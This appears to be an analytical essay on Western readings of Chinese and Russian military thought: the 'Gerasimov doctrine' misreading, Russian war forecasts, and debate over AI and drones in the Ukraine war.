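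In 2024, Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles and found many such doubts. Defense experts described problems with military data, sensors, communications networks and the testing of AI systems. Purchases are better evidence of adoption than articles. In 2025, Cole McFaul and colleagues at the same center analyzed 2,857 AI-related defense contract awards that China had announced in 2023 and 2024. China's military was evidently buying AI even as its experts worried about it, but a contract doesn't prove that the product works or that any unit fights differently because of it.

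Bassler and Noon (2021) give reasons to read the essays as aspirations. They noted that the PLA had not yet adopted a definition of intelligentization, "let alone a formal plan", and quoted one writer who expected *Star Wars* to "become a reality". Officers also have a reason to sound enthusiastic whatever they think, since China Brief noted that Xi Jinping is a great enthusiast for AI. Even so, Bassler and Noon thought the writings were useful because many of them agreed on a few themes.

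Larry Wortzel, a retired US Army colonel, takes some of this literature more seriously because of its source. His report for West Point's Modern War Institute uses work from the Academy of Military Science, which writes for the Central Military Commission's Joint Staff Department, and from the National Defense University, which educates future generals. Writers at both expect AI and biology together to transform war, and their ideas have a direct route to future PLA commanders. Newspaper essays reach the PLA less directly. Lyons Jones and Davis describe its official media as feeding into its concepts and doctrine from a lower level.

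At least one idea, intelligentized warfare itself, moved up into a leading textbook within about a year of the white paper's brief mention of it. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, argues that the National Defense University's 2020 edition of the *Science of Military Strategy* made intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future conflict and marked "a decisive doctrinal turn". However, a textbook does not have the force of an order, and Bassler and Noon still found no adopted definition in September 2021, a year after the new edition.

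McCauley's examples of theater commands and combined-arms battalions also support the idea that PLA theory foreshadows practice. But he chose them by looking back from reforms that took place, which leaves out theories that the PLA ignored. Finding out how often the PLA adopts such ideas would require starting with the old articles and counting how many of their proposals it adopted. The titles that Thomas collected from *China Military Science*, which go back to 1999, would be a place to start.

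## How the office read Russian military thought, from the "Gerasimov doctrine" to AI

The office began by studying the Soviet army, and its analysts could read Russian sources themselves, so they were well placed to correct other people's readings. In 2013 General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's General Staff, wrote an article that many in the West later took for a plan of hybrid war, in which a state combines propaganda, subversion and covert force with regular fighting. They called the supposed plan the "Gerasimov doctrine". In 2016 Charles Bartles, an analyst at the office, argued that they had misread the article.

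### How the label began

The *Military-Industrial Courier*, a Russian defense newspaper, printed Gerasimov's article in February 2013, and few people abroad noticed. Robert Coalson, an editor at the US-funded broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, found it in June 2014, three months after Russia annexed Crimea. Edwards's *Knowing the enemy* dates his translation to 21 June. In his introduction to the HuffPost version, Coalson wrote that the article closely mirrored what he had seen of the crisis in Ukraine.

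Coalson's introduction made Gerasimov's article sound more like a plan than it was. He quoted Gerasimov on how a thriving state can sink into civil war, wrote that "this is achieved" through nonmilitary measures combined with popular protest, and gave the goal as "a permanently operating front" across the enemy's territory. He had joined phrases from three separate passages into a method and a goal. The first passage is about the Arab Spring, the second describes a general change in how states fight, and the third gives an example of what weaker forces can do against stronger ones.

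The Internet Governance Project later complained that Coalson's employer had taken Gerasimov out of context. The complaint is too harsh, because Coalson also told his readers that the Kremlin believed the West regularly carried out such operations.

Coalson sent the translation to Mark Galeotti, a British specialist on Russian security, who posted it on his blog under the title "The 'Gerasimov Doctrine' and Russian Non-Linear War". Galeotti warned in the post that it "certainly isn't a doctrine", but others repeated the title without the warning. In Berlin Policy Journal's *The Gerasimov Doctrine*, he recalls that the Financial Times called Gerasimov "the general with a doctrine for Russia" and that Politico told readers Russia was probably using its new "chaos theory" on them.

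Galeotti (2018) retracted the label in *Foreign Policy*. There he says he coined it first, and "then came the annexation of Crimea", which made people believe in it. But in a journal article from the same year, which *There is no ‘new way of war’* (2018) quotes, he dates the blog post to July 2014, four months after the annexation. So nobody had used the label to predict Crimea. Coalson and Galeotti both already had Crimea in mind when they went back to the 2013 article.

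### Bartles's reading

*Military Review*, an Army journal at Fort Leavenworth, reprinted Coalson's translation in its January–February 2016 issue and ran Bartles's "Getting Gerasimov Right" directly after it. APAN (2015), a US military information-sharing site, also lists a copy of Bartles's paper, dated 29 December 2015.

Bartles first explained that Gerasimov's article, "The Value of Science Is in the Foresight", was a public exercise in foresight, which means working out what future wars will look like. Russian officers treat foresight as part of military science, and the General Staff is responsible for it. Gerasimov described trends and asked the Academy of Military Science, a Russian society of military scholars, for help in understanding them.

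The article itself supports Bartles. Gerasimov asks what modern war is and how the army should prepare for it, admits that some of his questions have "no answers" yet, and complains about the state of Russian military science. Near the end he quotes the Soviet theorist Aleksandr Svechin, who warned that every war has its own logic and that no template will fit it, an unlikely choice for a general presenting a template.

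Bartles also argued that Gerasimov was mostly describing an American way of war, as Russians saw it. Gerasimov's examples include the Arab Spring and the intervention in Libya, where foreign powers imposed a no-fly zone and a sea blockade while private military contractors worked with the armed opposition. Russian leaders regarded such events as Western operations to overthrow governments. Russian officers translated the English term "hybrid war" word for word as *gibridnaya voina* and applied it to the West.

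The most quoted detail, a four-to-one ratio of nonmilitary to military measures, comes from a diagram that the Russian newspaper printed with the article. It does not appear in the text on HuffPost. Bartles explained that the ratio describes conflict between states in general, though someone who saw it alone could take it as a Russian plan to use four times as much subversion as force. The nonmilitary measures include economic sanctions, political pressure and breaking off diplomatic relations. Western governments see these as ways to avoid a war, whereas Russian officers count them as part of one. By that definition, the sanctions that Western countries imposed over Crimea count as nonmilitary measures in the ratio. Gerasimov did not explain how to count "measures", so the ratio shows his emphasis rather than a measured quantity.

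Bartles's paper had at least one British reader, Edwards, who cites it. But people kept using the label "Gerasimov doctrine" after the paper appeared, even inside the US Army. Galeotti notes in *The view from the Kremlin* that the Army's Asymmetric Warfare Group used it in a handbook on Russian warfare. The handbook came out in December 2016, almost a year after *Military Review* published Bartles's correction. Senator Chris Coons also used the label, writing that Russia was employing the doctrine in an undeclared hybrid war on the West.

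### Whether Russian practice fit the label

Russia did behave in Ukraine much as Gerasimov had described, whatever he meant by it. He wrote that states now begin with political, economic and informational measures, make use of local protest, and add concealed military action. In his account, they turn to open force late, often calling it peacekeeping. In 2014 Russian commandos without insignia took Crimea almost without firing a shot. In the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, Russia relied on local gangs, nationalists and adventurers, backed by heavy propaganda. In *Russian Military Thought throughout the 2010s*, a student essay for a Ukrainian teaching site, Soklakov agrees that the article was no blueprint but finds in it the main principles of Russia's aggression from 2014 to 2022.

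Besides describing other countries, Gerasimov used the article to say what Russia should do. He wanted it to "perfect activities in the information space", which he thought offered wide possibilities for weakening an enemy, and he wanted scholars to develop a full theory of asymmetrical action. He also asked for simpler procedures for sending troops across foreign borders, a change that would do little to protect Russia from an uprising at home.

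Russian military authors have long discussed their own offensive ideas by attributing them to the enemy, which is a further reason for suspicion. Galeotti acknowledges this habit but answers that both the Russian literature and his conversations with officers show a sincere belief that hybrid war is a Western weapon. He adds that the army could not use a secret doctrine without it appearing in training programs and procurement plans.

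Resemblance is also weak evidence that the article guided anyone, because the methods are much older. Galeotti points to 1924, when the Soviet Union used troops without insignia, local proxies and the threat of invasion in a failed operation in Estonia. Carnegie Endowment (2019) dates the turn in Russian foreign policy to 1996, when Yevgeny Primakov became foreign minister and argued against US dominance of the world. It also describes the Russian military as carrying out national security policy that others make.

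Bartles's reading settles what the article was, but it doesn't establish what Russia would do. Generals who believe that the West successfully overthrows governments by subversion have a good reason to try it themselves. Bartles's point about the ratio makes this easier to imagine, since a government that regards sanctions as war may see its own subversion as fighting back.

ICDS (2018), an Estonian defense institute, was uneasy about the retraction and counted it among several "strange turns" in the Western debate. Some critics of the label later made mistakes of their own. In Berlin Policy Journal, Galeotti described the Kremlin as "fundamentally risk-averse, with no signs of further territorial ambition", but in February 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine on a scale Europe had not seen since 1945. The invasion also counts against the label, because Russia sent in armored columns at the start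 instead of saving open force for the end.

### Robots and forecasts of war

The argument about hybrid war drew attention away from what Gerasimov wrote about machines. He expected "walking, crawling, jumping, and flying robots" to fill future battlefields, and thought a fully robotic unit able to fight independently might be possible in the near future. He then asked what robots Russia needed and how it should fight an enemy that had them. The Chinese essay that the office translated six years later gave a more confident answer.

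Bartles's work with Lester Grau, the office's longtime specialist on Soviet and Russian tactics, dealt more with existing forces. One of their 2015 papers on the APAN list is about the Terminator-2, a heavily armed, crewed vehicle that protects tanks. Their 2016 handbook *The Russian Way of War* describes a planning method in which small staffs calculate the balance of forces with formulas and charts, and commanders choose from standard battle drills. Software can do such calculations fairly easily. In 2018 Grau and Bartles described how Russia was linking drones and other sensors through a command post to its artillery, so that guns could fire on a target soon after it was found. The automation sped up the flow of information, but an officer still made the decision.

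After leaving the office for MITRE, Thomas surveyed Russian military writing from 2012 to 2018 in *Russian Forecasts of Future War* (2019), which US European Command sponsored. Much of that writing concerns the initial period of war, the time just before and after the first shots, when Russian theorists expect each side to seek a decisive advantage. Makhmut Gareyev, one of the best-known theorists, thought fighting would move so fast that commanders would need scenarios and models ready in advance.

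AI has a small place in these forecasts. Thomas noticed that V. V. Kruglov and V. I. Yakupov, writing in 2017 about how to forecast war, mentioned neither AI nor quantum computing. He suggested that such discoveries might double the difficulty of forecasting, though he gave no basis for the figure. Other writers expected robots, usually as one item in a long list. In 2015 Sergei Chekinov and Sergei Bogdanov predicted that a war would open with electronic attacks and strikes from the air and space, with drones and robots in support.

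The lists also include stranger weapons. Chekinov and Bogdanov thought unconventional arms might cause earthquakes and typhoons, and another author included climate and genetic weapons. Thomas concluded that "an entire host" of new weaponry was "apparently under development", but his sources show only that officers had imagined these weapons. A year later, he again treated speculation as evidence of development, this time in Chinese essays on AI.

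Thomas and Bartles also used opposite rules for reading Russian accounts of an enemy. In 2012 Chekinov and Bogdanov warned that an aggressor would probably launch a large information operation in peacetime. Thomas wrote that Russia would have to counter such actions "or, more likely, take the initiative". Bartles's approach would treat the passage only as a description of what Russians feared. Either analyst could be right about a particular text, so both readings should be checked against what Russia does. Thomas made such a check in another case, where the Russian professor V. A. Kiselev had described three types of modern war using only American examples. Thomas pointed out that Russia had used all three in Syria.

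The war in Ukraine has since tested several of the forecasts. Vladimir Slipchenko, a general whom Thomas called one of Russia's most popular military authors, expected systems that find and strike targets at long range to replace masses of troops. Gareyev expected highly mobile fighting without continuous fronts. According to Task & Purpose, the office's 170-page study *How Russia Fights* found instead that Russian forces had returned to Soviet habits and favored "mass over maneuver, quantity over quality". The forecasters were much more accurate about the growing importance of reconnaissance and drones.

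### A drone maker on the limits of AI

In Issue 9 of the Foreign Military Studies Office's *OE Watch*, from 2025, Bartles presented the views of Dmitry Kuzyakin, a Russian drone designer who doubts that AI will dominate drone warfare. In a column in the newspaper *Izvestiya* on 5 September, Kuzyakin argued that people fight the drone war, and he saw no place in it for AI "terminators". If the enemy shoots down or jams a drone, he wrote, another arrives within minutes, so only disabling its crew brings lasting protection. Engineers support the pilots by adjusting and modifying the equipment, and they need to understand matters such as how radio waves spread.

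Kuzyakin knows the equipment, but he also has a commercial interest in it. Bartles identifies him as chief designer of the "Central Design Bureau of the Russian Aerospace Industry" and, separately, as head of the Center of Integrated Unmanned Solutions, a company that supplies drones for the war. These are almost certainly the same organization, because the initials after Kuzyakin's title in the Russian headline, TsKBR, are those of the company's Russian name. The mistake gives a businessman a second post that sounds official. His column offers no figures and claims that Russia is "undoubtedly" winning the technological race.

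AI is a smaller part of the translated column than of Bartles's commentary. Only one sentence of the excerpt mentions it, to dismiss "terminators". Bartles writes that AI cannot fully take over maintaining equipment and adjusting tactics in the field. This is a reasonable conclusion from what Kuzyakin says about engineers, but he does not draw it in the excerpt. The summary at the front of the issue goes further and gives an endless cycle of technology and counter-technology as Kuzyakin's reason for doubting AI. In the excerpt, he describes that cycle to explain why soldiers need scientific knowledge.

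Outside evidence from the same summer mostly supports his view. The Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian research group, examined new Russian systems, including Argus, a ground vehicle that carries several small attack drones and can release them from an ambush by remote command. The institute judged that operators still did most of the control work, as on the Ukrainian side, despite Russian claims of AI swarms and full autonomy. It also saw a gradual shift toward machines that make some decisions on board.

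Drones changed the fighting even without autonomy. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (2025) found that Russian drones were hitting targets just behind the Ukrainian front and helping Russian troops advance on important towns. Armies have usually needed crewed aircraft for such strikes, but dense air defenses had kept both sides from using them this way.

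Russia has also been reorganizing its forces to suit drones. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia's Drone Line Experiment* (2026), Russia's 2nd Combined Arms Army began its own "Drone Line" in the summer of 2025, partly in response to a Ukrainian program of the same name. The Russian military tracks how well each type of drone performs and uses the results to recommend improvements. Those results would be much better evidence for judging Kuzyakin's argument than his column is.

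By 2026 some analysts put more emphasis on software. Can Kasapoğlu of the Hudson Institute describes the war as a battle "fought at machine speed and dictated by algorithms". He still includes human command among the elements that make the new system work, so his view is not the opposite of Kuzyakin's. Software can help find targets and choose weapons faster while a person still flies the drone.

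### Russian and Chinese ideas compared

Russia and China each have writers who trust skilled people and writers who trust software. Gerasimov imagined a unit made up entirely of robots, while the PLA theorists whom McCauley studied still considered people the decisive factor. Kuzyakin's column and the Tencent article on the Beijing parade in the same issue, with its line about algorithms as ammunition, could suggest that Russians trust people and the Chinese trust software, but two opinion pieces are too little evidence for that.

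Russian and Chinese writers differ more clearly in experience. Kuzyakin wrote about a war in which his company's products were already in use. Russian specialists can see within weeks whether a new drone survives jamming, whereas Chinese authors have to rely on exercises, theory and other countries' wars.

The two militaries may also be sharing technology. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) noted reports that Russia was working with China on an automated command system for amphibious operations. The PLA would need such operations to invade Taiwan, so this work could bring Russian experience into Chinese planning more directly than published essays do.
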